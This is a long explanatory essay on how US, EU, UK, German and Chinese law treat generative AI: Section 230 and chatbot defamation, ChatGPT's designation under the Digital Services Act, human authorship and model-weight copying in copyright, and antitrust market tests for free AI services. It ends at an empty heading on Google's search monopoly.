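Chris Cox told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that his own law does not protect a service that helped to create or develop the content, so it "will not be a defense" when somebody challenges ChatGPT's own writing as illegal. Brown (2026) quotes the remark in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Judges give little weight to what a legislator says about a statute decades later, so Cox's view needs support in the words Congress enacted.

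The statutory definition mostly supports Cox. OpenAI trains and runs the model that composes the answer, so it is responsible at least "in part" for creating that answer. But Cox's wording would remove protection from a service that made any contribution, even correcting a user's spelling, whereas *Roommates.com* requires a contribution to what makes the content unlawful.

The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what other people have written, in response to a user's request. Nolan describes a version based on court decisions that treated software that sorts or matches users' content as neutral, since a model also applies the same process to everyone's prompts. But that software displayed sentences other people had written, while a model produces new ones, which is much closer to the "creation" in the statute.

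The statute's definitions offer a better argument for immunity. Services eligible for Section 230 include providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that "reorganize, or translate" it. A summary is a kind of digest, so Congress apparently expected some services to condense other people's words and still qualify. But a company that meets this definition must still show that someone else provided the information at issue. It probably could if its AI accurately translated a user's libellous letter, but it could not if the AI invented a theft conviction.

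*Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) adds a reply from law professor Eugene Volokh that people also form sentences by rearranging words they have encountered before. Nobody thinks this excuses them from libel. Baughman is one of Starbuck's lawyers, so her article is partly advocacy, but Volokh's point is a good one. She also reported in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output.

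The user's part in an answer is harder to dismiss. If a user tells a chatbot to write a news story accusing a neighbour of theft, the accusation comes from the user. Under *Roommates.com*, the company could argue that it added nothing unlawful. *Bouck* points the other way, because the fraudsters there also supplied the basic lie, but Meta's AI allegedly embellished it.

Jess Miers, a law professor whom Brown interviewed, thinks it is hard to justify liability when a user deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards. That may be sensible policy, but protection under Section 230 does not depend on safeguards. Miers herself expects that generative AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity, which only Congress could create.

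Brown also asks whether the chatbot could be the other provider. The statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and software is not normally either. Volokh warns that protecting companies from claims over libellous AI output would leave the victim with nobody to sue. With an ordinary false post, Section 230 still lets the victim sue whoever wrote it.

### When a company can appeal

Until an appeals court rules on AI-generated text, each trial judge has to decide the question anew. A Ninth Circuit decision of 10 August 2026 may delay such a ruling.

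*California v. Meta* arose from more than 3,000 lawsuits that accuse social media companies of making their apps addictive to young people. The trial judge had held that Section 230 blocked only some of the claims, and Meta and TikTok wanted to appeal at once. A party to a US federal lawsuit must normally wait for the final judgment to appeal, with a narrow exception for rulings that a later appeal could not effectively correct.

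The exception applied only if Section 230 gives immunity from being sued, because a trial would destroy that immunity and winning an appeal afterwards could not restore it. If Section 230 gives only a defence against liability, an appeals court can still reverse the judgment later. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that it gives only a defence, and dismissed the appeals.

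Meta had relied on a clause providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Nguyen replied that the clause only stops states from overriding Section 230, and that Congress grants immunity from suit explicitly when it wants to. The Ninth Circuit had sometimes used the phrase "immunity from suit" in earlier Section 230 cases but had never decided whether Section 230 grants such immunity. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to decide the question, had reached the same answer in 2016.

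Under the decision, an AI company that fails to get a defamation claim dismissed must now hand over internal documents, make its engineers available for questioning and perhaps go through a trial before it can appeal as of right, even if it is sure the judge has misread Section 230. The company may prefer to settle, even if it would have won the appeal. This gives an injured person more bargaining power, but they may have to wait years for a final answer.

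Critics think this defeats the purpose of the law. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that Section 230 is valuable because it ends bad cases early. It quotes a warning from the *Roommates.com* opinion that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) worries that smaller services unable to afford a long case may delete lawful posts to avoid one.

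Their concern about cost is reasonable, but Nguyen did not remove early dismissal. A judge can still dismiss a case at the pleading stage, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*, and can permit an early appeal. Meta had asked to appeal an earlier ruling this way, and the judge refused.

The delay could be long for generative AI. The law is unsettled, so judges have reason to let cases continue until they know more about how the system produced its answer. If the companies then settle, as Character Technologies did, no appeals court will rule.

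### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to settle the question in 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed immunity for claims involving an online service's use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill did not pass.

Brown opposes such a blanket exclusion because responsibility for an answer can depend on the user's request and the developer's safeguards. The bill's wording partly supports her objection. If a website used AI to translate a user's false review, a legal claim over the review would arguably "involve" generative AI, and the website might lose its protection for what the user wrote.

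In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a broader bill that would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. Repeal would expose companies to claims over ordinary posts as well as generated text. Like Durbin's AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Section 230 is a defence, so if generated text does not fit its definitions, the ordinary law of defamation, negligence and fraud applies. An injured person could then sue without any action by Congress, unlike the composers of 1908, who earned nothing from piano rolls until Congress passed a new law. Companies that want protection for their models' answers would need Congress to add an exemption.

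This advantage helps a plaintiff only if the underlying claim is sound. Walters had no damages, and securities law was an obstacle for the *Bouck* investors. Uncertainty about Section 230 can also discourage people from suing, particularly if they cannot afford to be the test case.

### Host or search engine in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 also divides online services into categories written before ChatGPT became popular. A *hosting service* stores information that users provide, at their request, and is not liable for illegal material unless it knows about the material and fails to act. ChatGPT is partly a host because it stores users' prompts and uploaded files. But its answers do not fit the definition, because users do not provide them. AI companies face much the same difficulty under Section 230.

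The DSA defines an *online search engine* as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns "results in any format". A written paragraph could be such a result, but ChatGPT can also answer from its training without searching any website. According to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, the main question was whether ChatGPT's live search function was a separate service or part of the whole. In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* urged the European Commission to look at what ChatGPT does for its users, and to classify it as a search engine even though it composes answers instead of listing links.

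The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. A service qualifies as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives a later figure of 159.1 million. ChatGPT was the first chatbot the Commission designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

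OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional rules. These include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which under the DSA range from the spread of illegal content to harm to children (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the remaining questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

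The Commission reached its decision about ten months after confirming that it was studying the matter, without waiting for a lawsuit or a new statute. The designation determines OpenAI's duties as a large service, but whether someone can claim damages for a false answer depends largely on national law.

A Munich court dealt with that question when two publishing companies sued Google because an AI Overview had linked them to fraudulent schemes. Search engines usually have some protection in such cases because they direct people to pages that others control. ASIS International (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that the overview's content was not its own. The judges called the overview "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each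 violation, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, but has said it will appeal.

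## "Author" and "copy" in copyright law

A company can be responsible for its chatbot's words under Section 230 without owning them. Ownership depends on copyright law, which in the United States gives the rights in a work to its "author", a word the Copyright Act of 1976 does not define. Copyright law also restricts who may make a "copy". In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and disagreed on whether a trained AI model can be a copy.

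### A machine named as the author

In May 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that his AI system, the Creativity Machine, had generated. He named the machine as the author and himself only as the owner, and wrote on the form that the machine had created the picture "autonomously". The U.S. Copyright Office refused because no human had made it.

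The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett looked for the meaning of "author" in what the rest of the Act assumes about authors:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
- Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
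- When an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the author's right to cancel certain transfers of the copyright.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, which implies that authors have them.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.
- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners and need repairs.

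If "author" could mean a machine, Millett observed, the Act would be talking about a machine's "widow".

The court relied on these provisions together, because a human author normally has all the attributes they refer to and a machine has none. It admitted that no single provision would settle the matter. Many authors have no children. Copyright protected books by married women in the nineteenth century even though the law did not let them own property, which weakens the argument from ownership. The lifespan argument is also weak, because the Act already sets a fixed term for some works and Congress could have applied it to machines.

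Millett also relied on history. The Copyright Office had written a human authorship requirement into its rules by 1973, and she inferred that Congress accepted this meaning when it used "author" again in 1976. An expert commission that Congress had set up to study computers reached the same view. It called the computer an "inert instrument" that, like a camera or a typewriter, does only what a person directs it to do. The commission's final report came out two years after the Act, and its description fits image generators less well than typewriters. But the report is still decent evidence of what people meant by "author" in the 1970s, which matters more to a US court than whether the description fits current technology.

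### Why a company can be an author

Thaler reasonably replied that authors need not be human, because US law already treats corporations as authors. A film studio, for example, can be an author even though it has no lifespan, widow or children. If an employee creates something as part of the job, it is a *work made for hire*, and the Act says that the employer "is considered the author".

Millett answered that the word "considered" does "the critical work". In her reading, a human employee creates the work, and the law immediately passes the author's status to the employer. If Congress had thought that a company could really be an author, it could have written that the employer "is" the author. This argument relies heavily on one word, but the Act's definition supports it. A work made for hire is one "prepared by an employee" or commissioned under a signed agreement, so a person creates the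 work before the law treats the company as its author.

Thaler also used the same rule to argue that the Creativity Machine was his employee, which made him the author. The court replied that the Act protects only "works of authorship", that this requirement applies to works made for hire too, and that authorship means human authorship, so the machine had no copyright to pass on to him.

When Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, his lawyers also pointed to the Act's definition of an "anonymous work" as one on whose copies "no natural person is identified as author". Patently-O's *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight* (2026) sets out his argument that Congress would hardly have needed this category if every author had to be a natural person. The simpler explanation is that the definition concerns what is printed on the copies, and a human novelist can leave her name off the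 title page.

Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative AI. The court saw little danger, since people can still own works they make with AI's help, and machines do not respond to incentives. Millett wrote that Congress can address the issue if somebody eventually builds a machine that does, like the android Data in *Star Trek*.

### What the Supreme Court left open

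The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It had also declined to hear Thaler's earlier case, which sought to have an AI system recognised as an inventor in patent law. Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so other appeals courts could still disagree with the D.C. Circuit. That seems unlikely, since the appeals court in Chicago had already held in 2011 that authors must be human.

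Few applicants will copy Thaler by naming a machine as the only author, and Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect. The more common question is how much a person must contribute to count as an author. Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges refused to consider this argument because he had not made it to the Copyright Office. The government also avoided the larger question. Its brief to the Supreme Court described a picture "for which no human author had been identified". Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, reads this wording as an attempt to confine the case to its unusual facts.

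For now, the working answer comes from the U.S. Copyright Office, whose current approach rests on its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published after it received more than 10,000 comments. The government's Supreme Court brief, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), quotes the report's main conclusion that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make a user the author. The Office asks how far a person controlled the *expression* in a work, meaning the particular words, lines and colours, not the idea behind them. A person who creatively selects or arranges AI-generated material can own that selection or arrangement. The report recommended no change to the Act.

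This is an agency's interpretation, and since *Loper Bright* judges do not have to accept it.

### From a prompt to an edited picture

Suppose an illustrator, Leila, asks an image generator for a fox in a yellow raincoat waiting at a bus stop. The idea is hers, but the system determines the fox's expression, the folds of the coat and the look of the street. In the Copyright Office's view, she owns no copyright in the picture, so a rival can print it on mugs without her permission.

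She then spends a weekend rewriting her prompt 200 times, asking for a sadder fox and heavier rain, until she gets a picture she likes. The Office would probably still refuse to register it, because it regards each new prompt as another instruction and not as control over the result. Its view is most open to challenge at this stage.

Next, Leila opens the picture in an editing program, removes the bus stop and paints a ferry queue in its place. She can register what she painted if it is creative enough and she disclaims the part the AI made. The rival may now copy the fox, but not the queue she painted.

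If a writer puts a dozen AI-generated pictures into a children's book with a story of her own, she owns the copyright in the story and the arrangement of the pictures. The US Copyright Office took this approach in 2023 to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting its text and layout but not its AI-generated images.

Leila would have had more protection if she had drawn the fox herself, uploaded the drawing and asked the system to colour it. She would then own the copyright in whatever remained visible of her drawing in the result. Two posters could therefore look almost identical but have different legal protection, depending on whether the fox began as a drawing or a text prompt.

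### The case about 624 prompts

Jason Allen's lawsuit is about whether repeated prompting can make someone an author. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he entered at least 624 prompts before editing the picture in Photoshop and enlarging it with another program. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and he sued in Colorado in 2024.

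Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard by expecting AI users to control every detail, when photographers get copyright even if chance plays a part in their pictures. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, the government replies that Allen's prompts gave Midjourney ideas and Midjourney made the expressive choices. The government adds that Allen could have registered his Photoshop work if he had agreed to disclaim the rest.

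Allen is right that photographers need to do very little to get copyright. A tourist's snapshot of a cathedral qualifies without any evidence of careful planning. However, the tourist at least decides where to point the camera and when to press the button, and the picture records what was in front of the lens. Allen is more like a customer who keeps asking a painter to try again. The customer may have strong views and excellent taste, but under US law the painter is normally the author. Allen's case is awkward because the painter is a machine, so the generated image has no author if he is not the author.

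The U.S. Copyright Office filed its main brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 16 January. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, a page run by supporters of Thaler's campaign, listed no ruling at the end of August.

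If the Office's reading survives, Allen and others who work mainly through prompts lose the power to stop people copying their pictures, as does a small business that generated its own mascot. Human illustrators gain, because a client who wants exclusive rights to a book cover has a reason to hire one. The public also gains a large supply of images that are free to use. Under the opposite reading, the biggest winners might be companies rather than artists like Allen, because a company could generate millions of pictures and then demand money from anyone whose work resembled one of them. An artist who had never seen the company's picture would have a defence, but might have to pay a lawyer to prove it.

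### The British definition of 1988

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The author is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, so the term does not depend on an author's lifespan.

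Under this rule Thaler would have had a plausible claim to his picture, because he built and ran the Creativity Machine and so made the arrangements on any reading of it. The rule is harder to apply to a modern chatbot, because the user types the request but the developer built and runs the system. English judges have given little guidance. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court held that the programmer had made the necessary arrangements for the images on the screen and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. A judge might treat someone who writes a detailed prompt more generously than the court treated the player.

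The word "original" creates a more serious difficulty. The 1988 Act protects literary and artistic works only if they are original, and section 9(3) does not remove that condition. In 1988 an English court would mostly have asked whether the work came from its author's own skill and labour and was not copied. Judges later adopted a test from EU law, under which a work is original if it is the author's "own intellectual creation" and reflects free and creative choices. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 that this remains the test in the UK.

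A work that falls under section 9(3) has no human author by definition, so it is hard to see whose creative choices it could reflect. If a person did make such choices, the work has a human author and does not need section 9(3). A court could give the section effect by applying a looser test of originality to computer-generated works, on the ground that Parliament must have meant the section to protect something, but no court has had to decide the question.

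In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation in which it favoured removing copyright protection for computer-generated works with no human author, unless people could show that the protection was beneficial. Its March 2026 report on copyright and AI also leaned towards removal. Repeal would require an Act of Parliament and would leave ordinary copyright in place for people who use AI as a tool. The main losers would therefore be businesses that publish fully automated material, such as machine-written market summaries.

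Parliament's early rule settled who the author was, but judges later changed the meaning of another word the rule depended on.

### Prompts in Beijing and a draft in Frankfurt

A Chinese court has accepted an argument much like Allen's. In February 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger named Liu used the portrait to illustrate a poem, without permission and without Li's watermark. Li sued in the Beijing Internet Court, which ruled for him on 27 November 2023 in *Li v. Liu*.

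The court held that the picture was Li's original work. He had written long lists of things to include and avoid, set the technical parameters, looked at the results and adjusted them, and the judges thought these choices reflected his own taste and judgement. They ruled out the model because Chinese law recognises only people and organisations as authors, and its designers because they had not chosen to make this picture. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

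American and Chinese law both require a human author, but they differ on what counts as a human contribution. The US Copyright Office looks at how closely the user controlled the finished image, while the Beijing judges looked at the effort and choices that led to it. Under the judges' approach, Leila would probably own the copyright in her fox by the end of the weekend. Their decision does not bind other Chinese courts.

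Requiring a human author also gives people who copy a new defence, since they can accuse the victim of using AI. Pfitzer (2026), in *Songtext geschützt trotz KI*, describes a German case. A woman wrote song lyrics about her own life in April 2025, and her partner used the AI music generator Suno to produce the song. About three months after its release, a singer published two versions of a song that used substantial parts of her lyrics. When the woman went to court, the singer argued that AI had written the lyrics and that nobody owned them. The woman had a rough draft dated 25 April 2025, the day she revised the text and gave it to her partner. The courts in Frankfurt sided with her, and the appeal court protected the lyrics even though Suno was used for the recording. Writers who throw away their drafts may find such an accusation harder to answer.

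### Whether a model is an "infringing copy"

To train an AI model, a developer copies a large number of works and uses them to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it produces. In the United States, this copying has led to many lawsuits over the "fair use" exception. The courts in London and Munich had to decide a separate question, whether the weights themselves were a copy of the works after training had finished. A US court in 1908 would easily have decided that they were not, since nobody can read a list of weights as a musician reads a score.

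Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. By the time of the trial, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It dropped that part of its claim, along with its copyright claim over the model's outputs. Its remaining copyright claim relied on the 1988 Act's rule on imports, which makes a person liable for knowingly importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

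Getty relied on those last words. Making Stable Diffusion involved copying Getty's photographs, so Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model in the UK. Getty argued that this was enough, whether or not the model still contained any of the photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, which *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) identifies as one of the judgment's main points of guidance. Downloaded software can therefore be an article, just as a pirated DVD can. But an article must be a copy to infringe, and she found that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Its weights were the result of learning patterns from them.

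Getty's reading follows the definition more literally, while the judge's gives some meaning to the word that Parliament was defining. The judge called this a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a later ruling that gave Getty permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in the second week of November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the appeal will leave other issues open. One is whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright, since Getty no longer claims that anyone did so.

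### Lyrics that a chatbot could recite

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would output them when given simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a named song.

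In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court concluded that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, because the texts it recited were too long and complex to be a coincidence. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the judges held that this covers text fixed in a model's weights. OpenAI objected that GEMA had not pointed to any specific data in the model that made up a song. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court did not think GEMA had to, because people could get the lyrics out again. The court found that the recited lyrics also infringed copyright, and it held OpenAI responsible for them rather than the users who had asked.

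EU law lets companies copy works for *text and data mining*, or automated analysis, in some circumstances. IRIS, a European legal newsletter, reports that the court thought this exception clearly did not cover memorised lyrics and did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

| | *Getty v. Stability AI* | *GEMA v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Nine song lyrics |
| Legal question | Is an imported model an "infringing copy"? | Is memorised text in a model a "reproduction"? |
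| What the court found in the model | Learned patterns, but no stored photographs | Lyrics that simple prompts could retrieve |
| Answer | No | Yes |
| Appeal | Court of Appeal, due for hearing in November 2026 | Pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich |

The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts treated the presence of the work inside the model as decisive, and they differed mainly in what they found there. If Getty had proved that Stable Diffusion would produce one of its photographs whenever somebody typed the photograph's title, the English judge would have faced a much harder case. She did find that some images with a version of Getty's watermark infringed its trade marks. Like the Munich court, she held the developer, not the person who typed the prompt, responsible for the output, as Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against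 Stability AI* notes.

The English and Munich courts seem to disagree about what it means for a model to contain something. The English judge emphasised that the weights result from learning and are not a store of pictures. The Munich court treated that as a technical detail once the model had reproduced the lyrics intact. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, written by a lawyer, describes parts of the German reasoning as helpful and others as unconvincing.

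### Who benefits from each reading of "copy"

Under the London court's reading, a company can train a model abroad on British photographs and sell it in Britain, so long as the model does not store the photographs. Photographers then have to sue in the country where the training took place. The ruling does not help companies that train in Britain, so it may encourage developers to train elsewhere.

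Under the Munich reading, OpenAI would need a licence to keep lyrics by GEMA's members in its models, which gives those members something to sell. The reading could also affect people who download models, because if the weights of a freely downloadable model contain a song, anyone who downloads it arguably makes another copy. But models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, so the reading favours writers of famous songs. It doesn't help an obscure lyricist whose words were used to train a model that cannot recite them.

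A later ruling, also not final, may help such writers more. On 31 July 2026 the same Munich court largely sided with GEMA against Suno in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de, says that the court barred Suno from reproducing the songs and from training its model on them without permission. Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages.

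Appeals judges in Germany may soon have guidance from the EU's Court of Justice, which is considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its chatbot, Gemini. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such advice but does not have to. Its decision on how to read the directive would bind courts throughout the EU, but not the Court of Appeal in London.

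## Monopoly tests based on price, applied to free AI services

Publishers and users with a grievance against an AI company can also turn to antitrust law, which limits what a monopolist may do. The law can reach chatbots even though most people pay nothing to use them, because the Sherman Act does not define a monopoly by its prices. Courts and agencies created the price tests and can revise them without waiting for Congress.

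The Supreme Court's definition of monopoly power also goes beyond price. In a 1956 case about cellophane, the Court defined it as the power "to control prices or exclude competition". A company may lawfully have that power if it won its customers with a better product, but it breaks the law if it gains or keeps the power in other ways, such as contracts that shut out rivals.

Some judges have ruled out antitrust claims because a service was free. In 2007, a California court held that antitrust law does not cover competition between free services, according to Eben's *Personal Data as a Price in Market Definition* (2021). Newman argued in *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (2015) that people usually give their attention or personal information in exchange for such services, and that courts have accepted both as payment in contract cases. He uses radio to show what happens when regulators overlook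 this exchange. After Congress relaxed the limits on station ownership in 1996, the Justice Department reviewed hundreds of radio mergers but never analysed whether listeners would suffer. Newman cites later research showing that the mergers made listeners give up more of their attention.

### How a one-dollar rise defines a market

A company can be a monopolist only in a particular market. The leading chatbot company may look powerful in a market for chatbots but much less so in a market for all ways of finding information. To decide where a market ends, agencies and courts often use the *SSNIP test*, named after a "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price". The Justice Department put the test in its merger guidelines in 1982, and courts later adopted it. The test is whether a single seller of a group of products could profitably raise the price, usually by 5%, and keep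 it there.

Suppose one company sold every chatbot subscription in the United States for $20 a month and spent $8 a month serving each subscriber. Its profit would be $12 per subscriber, a margin of 60%. With 1,000 subscribers, it would make $12,000 a month. A 5% price rise would add $1 to the price and increase the profit per subscriber to $13. If 76 people cancelled, the company would make $12,012 from the other 924, slightly more than before. If 77 cancelled, it would make $11,999, slightly less. Whatever the number of subscribers, the rise would increase profit as long as fewer than 5/(5 + 60), or about 7.7%, of them left.

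If a 5% price rise would still be profitable after some subscribers left, chatbot subscriptions are a market of their own. If too many would leave, economists add whatever those people would switch to and repeat the test on the larger group. The result depends heavily on the profit margin, because a company with a lower margin loses less profit with each subscriber who leaves. A company that kept only 20% of the price could lose up to 20% of its subscribers before the rise became unprofitable.

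Many people who cancelled a subscription would probably switch to a free chatbot, so the free versions may belong in the same market as the paid ones. But economists cannot run the test on the free versions, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero.

A test based on an imagined small fee would make a free service's market look larger, and the company weaker, than they really are. In 2007 another California court rejected a proposed market for one type of file-sharing software, partly because users might leave if it charged even a "nominal" fee. Newman's 2016 sequel, also called *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets*, objects that any fee is infinitely larger than zero. People also like free things more than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would predict, so many would leave a newly priced chatbot for a free alternative they considered worse.

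### Measuring quality, attention and data

One alternative is to ask whether a sole seller could profitably make its product slightly worse. China's Supreme People's Court favoured this approach in a case about Tencent's free messaging service. Newman doubts that it would always detect a powerful company. An online radio service, for example, spends most of its money on music licences and product development, so it would save little by lowering the sound quality and might choose not to. His objection is weaker for chatbots, because the company pays for computing every time the model answers and could save a lot of money by quietly giving free users a smaller model.

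A 5% drop in a chatbot's quality is hard to define. Cutting a daily limit from 20 messages to 19 is a 5% reduction, but a person who sends three messages a day would never notice. A small rise in wrong answers might matter a lot to a programmer but hardly at all to someone planning a birthday party.

Economists could instead ask how users would respond to an increase in what they give up. For a service that shows adverts, such as the free version of ChatGPT, where OpenAI began testing them in early 2026, the increase could be 5% more adverts. Newman points out that such changes are hard to compare, since a company could show more adverts but make each one shorter.

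Personal data is harder still to measure. Eben asks whether a service takes more when it collects a larger quantity of data or more sensitive data. A chatbot that began to store its users' medical questions might keep only a few more sentences about each person, but those sentences would be sensitive. Users also can't react to a change they haven't noticed. In one survey Eben discusses, about a quarter of respondents wrongly believed that Google and Facebook sold their data, and fewer than half knew that advertising paid for the services. Someone who objects to a free chatbot's data collection may also have to weigh it against a $20 subscription, which requires at least a rough idea of what the data is worth.

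Because more data can also improve the product, Newman would count an increase in data collection only if the company did not improve the service. This test would be difficult to apply to a chatbot company that trains its next model on users' conversations, since users give up their data now and may benefit months later.

Users who want compensation must also satisfy the Clayton Act of 1914, which lets people claim three times their losses from an antitrust violation, but only if it injured their "business or property". Money counts as property. Newman argues that attention and information should count too when people exchange them for a product, though he concedes that Congress probably had neither in mind. The federal government does not have to show such an injury, so it can bring cases that users might not be able to.

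Even if the courts accepted Newman's reading, users would need credible evidence of harm. Facebook users who sued Meta lost in September 2025, before trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025), the judge found "too great an analytical gap" between the facts and the conclusions of the users' expert.

### What a court did when it could not run the test

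In its own case against Meta, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claimed that Facebook and Instagram held a monopoly in "personal social networking", where it said their only competitors were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on 18 November 2025. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), his opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, explains how to adapt the SSNIP test to free apps. A court should ask whether a company that controlled both Facebook and Instagram would make them about 5% worse than under competition, perhaps by adding adverts. If doing so would lose it too much of its users' time to TikTok, TikTok belongs in the market.

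Nobody had measured this, so Boasberg looked at other evidence of where users go. He thought the best evidence was an experiment by John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their time on Facebook or Instagram, and they cut that time by about two-thirds.

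List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before. A ratio above 1 suggested that people were using the app as a replacement, not just filling the time as they usually would. For people who cut back on Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. If the FTC had been right about the market, Facebook and Snapchat should have had the highest ratios.

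Boasberg also considered how Americans responded when TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025. They used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measurement.

He acknowledged that none of this was a SSNIP test. A shutdown removes a product completely and $4 an hour is a large incentive, so the evidence shows which apps people prefer as replacements, but not how many would leave if Instagram became 5% worse. Boasberg therefore judged overall that TikTok and YouTube competed too strongly with Meta for it to be a monopolist. The FTC had offered no measurements of its own to counter Meta's.

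The FTC had also tried to prove Meta's power directly, arguing that more adverts amounted to a higher price. Users dislike adverts only slightly. When Facebook stopped showing them to a small group of users, that group spent only 7% more time there. In Europe, where Meta sold versions without adverts for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than one user in 10,000 had bought one. Meta had also made its adverts more relevant and added many features, so Boasberg did not accept that the apps had become worse overall.

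He left open the possibility that the apps had improved but would have improved more with stronger competition, though he called direct proof of this "elusive". Such proof would be even harder to find for chatbots, because models improve so quickly that a dominant company could collect more data, show more adverts and still offer a better product every year.

Boasberg also held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, not when it bought Instagram in 2012 or when the FTC sued in 2020. He said personal social networking might once have been a separate market. The FTC has appealed. An agency that spends five years on a case about chatbots could easily find that the market it described has disappeared.

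### Google's search monopoly and the arrival of chatbots

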